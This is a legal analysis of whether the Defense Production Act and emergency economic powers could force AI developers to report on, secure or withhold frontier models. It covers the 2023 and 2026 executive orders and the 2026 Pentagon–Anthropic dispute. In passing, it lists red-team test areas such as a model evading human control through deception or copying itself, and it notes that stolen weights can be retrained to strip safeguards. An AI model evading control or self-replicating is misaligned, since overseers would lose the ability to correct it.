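# The Defense Production Act and Emergency Economic Powers as Means of Compelling AI Secrecy

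## What would compelled AI secrecy involve, and which laws might require it?

Compelled AI secrecy is the use of government power to make a private company withhold an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or something learned with one, from others. The United States has no statute written for this purpose, so the most relevant laws are two older and broader ones. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the President direct private industry for national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President regulate transactions with a foreign element during a declared national emergency.

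Neither the DPA nor IEEPA mentions AI models. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reviews the federal powers that might apply to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It lists the DPA first and counts IEEPA among the more promising options, but concludes that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing such models. Compelled secrecy is narrower than such a system in that it might apply to only one company and one model, but harsher in that it can stop people from speaking.

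### What there is to keep secret

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what the function does. Developers set the weights through training, in which software runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training a frontier model takes scarce chips, a great deal of data and months of work, and it produces a set of files.

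Anyone who copies those files, and has the hardware and the comparatively small program needed to run them, has the model without paying to train it. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice the loss, and no one can recall the copy. An ordinary customer, by contrast, sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, so the company can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close the account. Someone with a copy of the weights avoids these controls and can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A government that fears a rival state or a criminal group will therefore worry about the weights first.

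The government may worry as much about what a model has discovered as about the model's weights. A new way to break a cipher might fill only a few pages, or a single researcher might remember it. Good server security protects a huge file of weights fairly well, but it does little to keep a result secret once twenty people have read it.

In the most prominent recent case of such a finding, the companies involved chose secrecy themselves. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security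 around their most capable models. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quoted a British official whose agency had been briefed by the US National Security Agency. He called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

The case for keeping the method secret was fairly strong. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so a software patch to one product will not remove them. Users have to move to newer standards built on different mathematics, and the two companies do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Publishing the method would help attackers in the meantime. But secrecy of this kind does little more than delay attackers. Two teams had made the discovery separately, and the companies themselves pointed out that American laboratories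 are not the only ones. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from similar discoveries.

Anthropic did not treat every such result as a secret. Earlier in 2026, its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described in some detail an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the company also disclosed a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards in the week of the joint statement, and that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. The company was deciding case by case, with the government's advice, what the public could safely know.

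The joint statement does not mention a legal order. According to Caputo and colleagues, when Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton commented on the affair, he appealed to the companies' promises in the White House Accord. That accord is a set of voluntary AI safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). A promise may be enough while a company and the government want roughly the same thing. The legal question arises when a company intends to publish a method, sell a model or post its weights for anyone to download, and the President wants to stop it.

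### Four demands

A President in that position might make any of four demands.

1. *Reporting.* The company must tell the government what it holds, for instance that a model exists, what it can do and how the company guards it.
2. *Access controls.* The company must limit who may reach the weights, and keep up the physical and digital safeguards that enforce those limits.
3. *Nondisclosure.* The company must not publish, release or describe something it holds. A government order to this effect is a nondisclosure order.
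4. *Government custody.* The government holds the weights itself, or decides who may hold them.

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI did a version of the first three by choice. Their statement mentions no handover of weights.

The later demands on this list do not necessarily include the earlier ones. A company could fully obey a nondisclosure order and still leave its weights on a badly guarded server. The government could take a copy of the weights while the company's researchers went on describing the model at conferences. The demands also affect different interests. A reporting rule requires a company to do paperwork and give up some confidentiality. Access controls cost it money and constrain its staff. A nondisclosure order restricts speech, and custody takes or burdens property. A statute that plainly supports one demand may therefore not support another.

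Laws that require companies to report information often contain a confidentiality clause, which readers can mistake for a duty of silence on the company. Section 705 of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* lets the President require information from companies, and its confidentiality clause, subsection (d), protects what they hand over. If the President deems the information confidential, or the company asks for confidential treatment, no one may publish it unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. A willful breach can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

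But subsection (d) protects information the government has "obtained under this section". On the natural reading, that binds the officials who receive a company's report, and nothing in the subsection stops the company from publishing its own copy. The exception allows the President to release a company's secret but gives no power to make the company keep one.

The Atomic Energy Act, as Bullock and colleagues note, forbids the disclosure of "Restricted Data" relating to nuclear weapons. Ordinary classification normally doesn't cover an AI model that a company built with its own money and staff, because it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls.

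To test the two laws, suppose that a US developer has trained a frontier model at its own expense and has not released it. During testing, the model found a way to break encryption that banks and hospitals use. Foreign investors own part of the company, some researchers with access to the weights are foreign nationals, and overseas customers pay to use the company's older models. The developer plans to publish the finding and then release the model, but the President wants to stop both.

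### The Defense Production Act

The President needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to give such an order. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 1952 when it rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The first statute to consider is the DPA. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on it to require reporting from AI companies, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic.

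Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, to get factories making what the armed forces needed. Its seven original titles let the government, among other things, requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labor disputes and restrict credit. Those four powers ended in 1952 and 1953, and Congress formally repealed their titles in 2009. The loss of the requisition title matters for secrecy because that title gave the government its plainest authority under the act to take property.

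Three titles remain.

Title I is the compulsory part. Under it, the President can issue a priority order, or rated order, which requires a company to put a contract ahead of its other work if the President considers that contract necessary or appropriate for national defense. The company may also have to accept the contract if the President finds it capable of the job. Title I also allows allocation orders, which control how materials, services or facilities are distributed. Willful disobedience is a crime, with the same modest maximum penalties as under section 705. The President can use these powers without first declaring an emergency.

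Title III lets the government make or guarantee loans, buy goods or promise to buy them, and subsidize production. The government might use it to help pay for a more secure data center, but a company could decline the money.

Title VII contains the general provisions, including the definitions and section 705. Section 705 is broadly worded and lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, as necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act. The power also covers studies of American industry's capacity to support national defense, and it would last two years beyond the act's expiration. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements among companies and gives those that follow the terms a defense against antitrust suits. Rival AI developers might use such an agreement to set common security practices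 for their model weights, though none would have to join.

Most of these powers depend on the phrase "national defense", which Congress has defined to cover much more than the military. The definition in federal law includes military and energy production and "any directly related activity". Congress has also added stockpiling and military aid to foreign nations (1953), space (1970), emergency preparedness (1994), the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure (2003), and homeland security (2009). Critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health.

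The hypothetical developer's finding easily fits this definition. Encryption that guards banks and hospitals is a large part of what protects critical infrastructure today, so a program to keep it working while users switch to something better looks like infrastructure protection. Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime tool into a general instrument of economic intervention, under a definition of national defense that keeps expanding. That is a fair description of how the act has developed, but Congress wrote much of the expansion into the law, and a company would struggle to persuade a court to ignore that text.

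The definition of national defense sets the purposes for which the President may act, but it doesn't specify what the President may order. An order to keep a finding secret could serve national defense without being a priority order, an allocation order, or a request for information.

The act also has to be in force, which isn't guaranteed because most of its powers expire unless Congress extends them. Congress has done so more than 50 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2013). In August 2026, the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave 30 September 2026 as the next expiry date. President Trump invoked the act for petroleum production on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026), so the administration was treating it as in force three weeks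 after that date.

### Emergency powers over foreign commerce

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to give presidents a peacetime power over foreign economic dealings, with more limits than the wartime law they had been using until then. The act is best known for sanctions, in which the Treasury freezes the assets of a foreign government, company or person and forbids Americans to do business with them. To use the act, the President must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in large part from outside the United States. The President may then investigate, regulate or prohibit a wide range of transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

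The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs the declaration. It requires the President to declare an emergency publicly, name the statutes he or she means to use, and inform Congress, but it gives the President no power over companies or property. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, as presidents routinely do. Congress can end one sooner by joint resolution, which the President can veto.

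The hypothetical developer's foreign ties, which hardly mattered under the DPA, are central here. Its foreign shareholders may give foreigners an interest in the company's property. Showing the weights to a foreign researcher, or selling the model to a customer abroad, may count as a transaction within the President's authority. If the company had only American owners, staff and customers, the President would have to find a foreign interest elsewhere, perhaps in the people likely to download the model, or rely on the DPA.

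## What did the 2023 reporting order require, and what replaced it?

Of the four demands, reporting has the clearest precedent under the DPA. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026, he signed another order that invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release but does not require it.

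### Who had to report, and about what

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

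The order also covered anyone, including individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's location and computing power.

Nobody knows for certain what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the order used the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one), so a model with 500 billion weights would cross the main threshold after about 33 trillion tokens.

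A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data center, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, performing 10²⁶ operations would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs reach only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, so the order in effect covered clusters that could train a reportable model within several weeks.

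A company above the model threshold had to report on three subjects:

1. *Training.* The company had to describe its current and planned training, and the physical and digital security that protected the process against sophisticated attackers.
2. *Weights.* It had to state who owned and possessed the weights and what it did to protect them.
3. *Red-team results.* It had to hand over the results of tests in which people try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, and describe what it had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on such testing, the company had to include any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

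Separate provisions covered foreign customers who train models on American cloud services. They rested on IEEPA and an existing national emergency over cyberattacks, as Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75*.

### Would the hypothetical developer have had to report?

The developer in the running example has a frontier model and an unpublished way to break encryption. If the model's training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have had to report it, starting at the planning stage, long before anyone knew of the attack. Below that figure, it would have owed no report on the model under the interim thresholds, however dangerous the model turned out to be. A fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing. The developer might still have had to report its computing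 cluster if it owned a large enough one, but that report would not have covered encryption.

If the training run was large enough, the company would plainly have had to report who held the weights and how it guarded them. It is less clear whether it would have had to report the attack, because the order's list mentioned software vulnerabilities, and a weakness in a cipher's mathematics isn't a flaw in any particular piece of software. If the company's testers had turned the weakness into a working attack on a bank's systems, the result would look like an exploit, and leaving it out of the report would be hard to defend. A proof on paper that the cipher was weak might have fallen outside the list.

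Either way, section 4.2 would not have delayed publication or release. The company could have posted both the attack and the weights online the morning after it filed a truthful report.

### The survey, the proposed rule and the revocation

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and studies American industry, handled this work. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. By September it had answers from major developers and computing providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

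A survey collects information once, so the Bureau published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024 to make reporting continuous. Companies would send notices every quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, covering any reportable training run or cluster planned for the following six months. The Bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would get 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

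The Bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take new respondents 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, a small burden for a firm that can afford such a training run. The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models but moved biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. The second change would have extended reporting to companies that train one model across several sites.

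The proposal also added a fourth subject, covering other information about the safety and reliability of models and any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The Bureau attributed this subject to the order, but section 4.2 lists only three. The addition matters for the hypothetical developer because it would have covered the encryption attack without any argument over what counts as a software vulnerability.

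Even so, the government might have heard about the attack late. If the model found it on 20 April, five days after a quarterly date, the next notice would have been due on 15 July. If the Bureau had sent its questions that day, the answers would have been due on 14 August, nearly four months after the discovery. Such a schedule is useful for following an industry's progress but gives poor warning of a single dangerous result.

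The proposed rule never took effect. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to Taft's *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration*. The Commerce Department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the proposal among rules at the final stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The proposal would have added a section 702.7 to the Bureau's survey regulations, but the online copy in Counsel Stack's *Industrial Base Surveys* ends at 702.6.

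It is less clear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn the proposal. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a digest of the department's 2026 agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists it as neither pending nor withdrawn. But the digest covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission proves little.

### What section 705 allows

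The revocation withdrew the President's instruction to Commerce but did not repeal Section 705, the statute behind it, which remains in the U.S. Code. In the proposed rule, the Bureau traced its authority to an older delegation, Executive Order 13603. A future administration could therefore survey AI companies again without new legislation, provided Section 705 is still in force.

The section has two purposes, enforcing or administering the DPA and studying industry's capacity. Congress spelled out the second only in 2003, in a sentence beginning "The authority of the President under this section includes". The wording suggests that Congress was confirming a power the President already had.

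The law also limits how officials use the power. The President must issue regulations ensuring that a competent authority defines the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts. The regulations must also ensure that, before demanding information, officials establish that no "adequate and authoritative data" are available from another agency. A company can supply a certified true copy instead of its original records, and a witness under subpoena may bring a lawyer and record the testimony.

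If a company ignores a subpoena, the President can apply to a federal district court, which may order the company to testify or produce the documents and may punish a refusal as contempt. Willful failure to file a required report is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 ($1,000 until 1992) and up to a year in prison. The next section of the act lets the President seek an injunction against a violation. For a company that spends billions of dollars on training, a judge's order is more serious than the fine.

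If officials had already heard a rumor of the encryption attack, they could use these powers to define an inquiry into threats to the cryptography that defense suppliers use, then subpoena the developer's test results without waiting for the next quarterly report. They would learn what the company knew, but they could not use the subpoena to stop it from telling others.

### Could the confidentiality clause silence the company?

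Subsection (d), set out earlier, is most naturally read as binding the officials who receive a report and leaving the company free to publish its own copy. A government lawyer could argue that it binds the company too, because it forbids publication without specifying by whom and penalizes "any person" who willfully violates it. It also applies whenever the President deems information confidential, even if the company did not ask for protection. On an aggressive reading, the President could require a report on the encryption attack, declare its contents confidential, and then prosecute the developer for publishing them.

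The text gives reasons to reject that reading. The clause protects information "obtained under this section", but the developer had its discovery before anyone asked for it. The clause also lets "the person furnishing such information" request confidential treatment, which makes sense as a protection for the company. It would be strange if making that request exposed the company to prison for discussing its own business.

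The section's history supports the same reading. From 1953 to 1992 the clause had a second paragraph covering information collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency. That paragraph barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Department of Justice. Congress was evidently concerned with what the government did with information it held. The Bureau has read the clause in a similar way. Its 2024 proposal promised respondents "all the protections of section 705(d)", an unlikely description of a rule that would stop respondents from speaking.

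The aggressive reading would also have absurd results outside AI. The Bureau's ordinary surveys cover employment, supply chains and finances. If answering a survey barred a company from disclosing the information it had provided, a manufacturer could break the law by telling its shareholders how many people it employs.

The words "any person" would still cover a contractor who analyzed the reports for Commerce and then leaked them, and probably a rival company that received a copy from an official. Subsection (d) can therefore keep a developer's security arrangements from spreading once the government has them. This matters because a collection of such reports would be a valuable target for spies.

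The order was also limited in what it could do for access controls because it required companies to report their security measures, not to adopt any. A company had to report the measures it had "taken to protect those model weights", but if it kept the weights on an ordinary office server with a shared password, it could comply by saying so. Only a false answer might have been a crime. For cloud providers, by contrast, Biden relied on IEEPA and told Commerce to propose rules that would require action, such as ensuring that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities.

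Reporting might still have improved security indirectly, because few executives would want to tell the government in writing that they had no plan against theft by a foreign state. The Bureau also said it would use the answers to decide whether to act "to prevent the theft or misuse" of models. But any such action would need another legal basis, because section 705 only lets the government collect the answers.

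### Did Commerce stretch section 705?

Critics of the 2023 order have a reasonable case that it turned a research tool into a form of regulation. A 2015 Bureau of Industry and Security rule described the agency's surveys as collecting information on the "health and competitiveness" of American industry. That rule was uncontroversial and drew only two public comments. A typical survey supports a study of one sector and ends when the study does. The proposed AI rule had no end date. It would have required companies to disclose plans as well as facts, and it covered test results on subjects that have little to do with industrial capacity, such as a model's ability to copy itself.

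The link to the DPA was also weak. When Biden signed the order, the government was not using priority orders or DPA loans to get frontier models built, so there was hardly a program to administer. Commerce had to rely on the power to study industry. It argued in its 2024 proposal that makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know, Commerce said, how many companies can build such models, whether the models work reliably, and whether an attacker could disable or manipulate them. Commerce added that the government must also prepare for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons.

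That reasoning could apply to almost any general-purpose technology, since the armed forces also depend on spreadsheets and operating systems. But the statute is broad. It lets the President require reports "by regulation", leaves the judgment of what is necessary or appropriate to "his discretion", and allows demands on "any person", not only companies that sell to the Pentagon.

Under the wording of section 705, Commerce probably had the better argument for the January 2024 survey and a respectable one for quarterly updates, since a fast-moving industry's capacity changes from quarter to quarter. Its position was weakest on the fourth subject, because a demand for any information about risks to national security is hard to reconcile with the requirement that officials define an inquiry's scope in advance. Commerce could have narrowed that subject in the final rule, but the revocation came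 before it had to and before a court could rule on the dispute.

The objection would have been much stronger if Commerce had used the reports to approve or reject models. The order and the proposed rule gave it no such power. A company had to answer the Bureau's questions but did not need its permission to train or release a model.

### The voluntary order of June 2026

For more than a year after the revocation, no executive order required developers to report or gave them a general procedure for doing so. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order invokes the President's general authority under the Constitution and laws and does not mention the DPA.

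The order replaces the computing threshold with a test of what a model can do. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring a model's ability in cyber operations, and has the Director of the National Security Agency decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". This addresses the main gap in the 2023 thresholds, because a model that can break encryption might qualify even if its training took less than 10²⁶ operations. But because the standard is classified, a company can't determine in advance whether its model is covered and has to ask.

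Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days before public release, and industry representatives objected that this would slow their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The 30-day period ends when trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive the model. That may happen well before public release, so the government could see the model more than 30 days before the public does.

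The government's access is subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". As in section 705, these terms most likely protect the developer from careless or self-interested officials. An agreement under the framework could also require the developer to keep information secret, but only if the developer accepted that term.

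The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing models. The law firm Skadden's client note *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) likewise found no licensing or preclearance requirement in the order. The disclaimer prevents officials from citing this section as authority for a licensing system, but it does not forbid them to use another law, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing statutory authority. The order leaves the President's powers under the DPA and IEEPA unchanged.

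The Trump administration had also used compulsion. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' willingness to cooperate. A developer may share a model early to avoid a harsher order later, or may hesitate to reveal a capability that could provoke one.

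The same analysis points to several weaknesses in the framework. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. Participating companies may face probing questions about their training data and model design. The government would also be gathering sensitive details in systems that hostile states have strong reason to attack, without the mandatory coverage that the 2023 order would have provided.

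The 2026 order allows the hypothetical developer to consult the government but does not require it to. The developer could give the National Security Agency access to the model for a month and ask for advice about the encryption attack, or it could refuse and publish the attack. Because the framework deals mainly with access to models, a company could even participate fully and still publish on its own schedule. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, but that too depends on voluntary cooperation.

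### Agreements among competitors

Voluntary secrecy is harder when several companies hold the same secret. If two laboratories have found the same attack, it does little good for one to keep quiet unless the other does too. But antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and a promise by rivals to delay their models or withhold research might look like an agreement to restrain trade.

Voluntary agreements under section 708 of the DPA offer a way around this problem. The President or a delegated official can bring competitors together to make one when conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense. Government officials sponsor the agreement and attend the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that the same purpose could not reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition. A participating company has a defense against antitrust claims if it proves that it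 followed the rules, unless it acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. A similar defense covers some breaches of contract that an agreement causes during an emergency, which could help a developer that has already sold access to a model it now wants to withhold.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in August 2020 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI developers could coordinate under a similar agreement. They might set common security practices, share warnings about attempted thefts, or agree not to publish an attack on encryption before a set date. Executive Order 14409 asks companies to collaborate on closely related work but does not invoke section 708.

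The procedure is not very secret, because the government must give public notice of an agreement, though officials can close meetings on sensitive matters. An attacker could learn where to look from a notice that the leading AI companies had agreed not to discuss a certain kind of cipher, so officials would have to describe the subject in very general terms. Joining is also optional, so the hypothetical developer could publish the encryption attack the day after every other laboratory had agreed to keep it secret for a year.

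## Can the Defense Production Act force a company to secure or withhold a model?

A developer that answers every question under section 705 can still publish what it has found. To prevent publication, the President would need power over the company's conduct, and the DPA's main power of that kind is in Title I. Congress wrote Title I to get supplies to the armed forces quickly. Whether it also lets the President keep a model or a discovery from the public depends on a few phrases in 50 U.S.C. 4511.

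### What Title I lets the President order

The section, titled *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, begins by authorizing the President to issue priority orders, which put defense contracts ahead of a company's other work. If a developer has promised computing time to a bank and the Pentagon places a priority order for the same hours, the bank has to wait. The clause excludes employment contracts, so the President cannot use it to make a researcher take a government job.

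A company could defeat this priority system by declining government contracts altogether. Congress therefore let the President require anyone capable of the work to accept and perform such contracts, but only "for the purpose of assuring such priority". On a strict reading, the President can use this power only to make sure the government is served first, not to impose any agreement officials want.

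The allocation power is broader. It covers materials, services and facilities, and the President decides the manner and extent of an allocation and can attach any conditions he thinks serve national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the government used this power during the Korean War to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. A government lawyer looking for authority to impose secrecy would probably start with the statute's phrase "upon such conditions".

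Presidents have seldom tested those words. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, examines how the act might apply to AI. Rozenshtein quotes Baker as saying that the allocation clause is the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Baker's brief, published by the Georgetown University research center CSET, suggests keeping allocation for emergencies, such as a war or a foreign breakthrough in AI that gives another nation a decisive security advantage.

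Subsection (b) limits priorities and allocation only when the President uses either power "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market." The President must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs for it without disrupting its normal civilian distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship.

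The statute requires these findings only for control of general distribution. The Pentagon can move its order for radar sets ahead of an airline's without anyone finding that radar is scarce, because this does not control the general distribution of radar. Summaries can overstate the limit. In its August 2026 overview of a bill to reform the DPA, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the President may not use Title I authorities unless the findings are in place.

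Congress adopted this limit in 1953, as the Korean War was ending, to keep priorities and allocations for defense production while generally ending them in the civilian market, according to notes in the U.S. Code. A later subsection on energy has a wider limit, requiring a finding of scarcity before the President uses that subsection for any priority order or to control the distribution of materials, services or facilities. Subsection (b) mentions only a "material", so an order that controls the distribution of a service might fall outside its limit.

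The findings can be brief. In March 2020, President Trump found in one sentence that the health and medical resources needed against COVID-19, including protective equipment and ventilators, met the criteria. He then let the Secretary of Health and Human Services identify more. A president could easily write a similar sentence about model weights, but it would be harder to defend, because hospitals in 2020 were plainly short of the goods Trump listed.

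### Are model weights a material or a service?

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* says that the act's term "materials" includes raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and items of supply, as well as technical information or services "ancillary to the use of" such things. The act's definitions were not written with AI models in mind. A model licensed to customers as a set of files is fairly easy to call a product. It is harder to classify weights that have never left the developer's servers, although the word "includes" leaves the list open.

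The encryption attack fits even less well. A maintenance manual is ancillary to the use of a jet engine, but nobody needs to know how to break a cipher in order to use it. The government could answer that users of security products need to know about the attack so that they can replace the vulnerable ones, but that would be a reason to tell them about the attack rather than withhold it.

The Act's definition of "services" covers any effort needed for, or incidental to, developing, producing, distributing or using an industrial resource or a "critical technology item". It also covers efforts for other national defense programs. The President may designate any technology as critical if it is essential to national defense, and materials that use or derive from it then become critical technology items. Running a model for customers is plainly a service, and training, testing and guarding one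 could also qualify.

Classifying a model as either a material or a service has drawbacks for a government that wants secrecy. If the weights are a material, the allocation power covers them, but the civilian-market limit may apply too. Officials may avoid that limit by calling the model a service, but they then have to explain how an order against posting a file regulates a service. Data centers raise fewer difficulties because "facilities" include buildings and the services relating to their use.

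### When a company may refuse a rated order

Subsection (d) of section 4511 requires agencies that hold Title I powers to issue rules on how they use them. For industrial resources, the President has delegated the powers to the Commerce Department, which lets agencies such as the Pentagon place rated orders for approved programs. Commerce's rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations. A company must normally accept a rated order, but 15 C.F.R. 700.13 lists grounds for refusal, and a developer might use three of them:

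- The buyer will not or cannot meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

The exception for items a company makes for its own use fits the hypothetical developer well, because the developer has used its new model only internally. The government would reply that the developer has sold access to older models for years and that the new one is the latest version of the same product. That argument is reasonable for a modest upgrade, but less persuasive for a model that the developer hasn't yet decided how to sell, or has built to do something its earlier models could not.

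All three grounds for refusal apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Commerce can therefore remove a ground, but it cannot give itself a power that the statute does not grant. The Pentagon would need Commerce's help to remove a ground, or a new delegation from the President.

A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, or ten if the order carries the higher of the two priority ratings. An order for emergency preparedness can require a reply within 12 hours if a hazard is imminent, and within six if it has already occurred. If officials treated the encryption attack as an imminent hazard, the developer might have only 12 hours to decide.

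A rated order must also state a delivery date, and "immediately" does not count. Although this is a minor formality for a purchase of radar sets, it is an obstacle to an order for secrecy, because the company has nothing to deliver.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA to get more access to a model, whereas a secrecy order would restrict access. The department had bought Anthropic's model Claude and originally agreed to a usage policy that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions.

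Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials at the meeting threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and also to invoke the DPA and use its software whether or not the company agreed. Anthropic also stood to lose its government contract, according to Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The threat to declare Anthropic a danger to the military's supply chain was hard to reconcile with the threat to invoke the DPA, which treated its product as essential to national defense.

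Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Anthropic still refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk instead of issuing a DPA order. The designation led to lawsuits, but because there was no such order, the courts had no reason to decide whether Title I could have overridden Anthropic's terms.

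The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that the threat's legality depended on what the government was asking for. Demanding priority access to the same Claude that other customers get would have been an ordinary use of the act. But the Pentagon might demand the existing model without the contractual restrictions, or demand that Anthropic retrain it to remove its safeguards.

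If the Pentagon wanted only the restrictions removed, it could argue that Claude would be the same product with the same weights, sold on different terms. The allocation clause lets the President set conditions. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions were part of the service and that it sold Claude to nobody without them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Rozenshtein's readers that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favored the government.

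The regulation supports Anthropic's side more than that conclusion might suggest. It lets a company reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act also forbids a company from imposing different terms on rated orders than on comparable orders. This rule makes most sense if the government ordinarily buys on the same terms as other customers.

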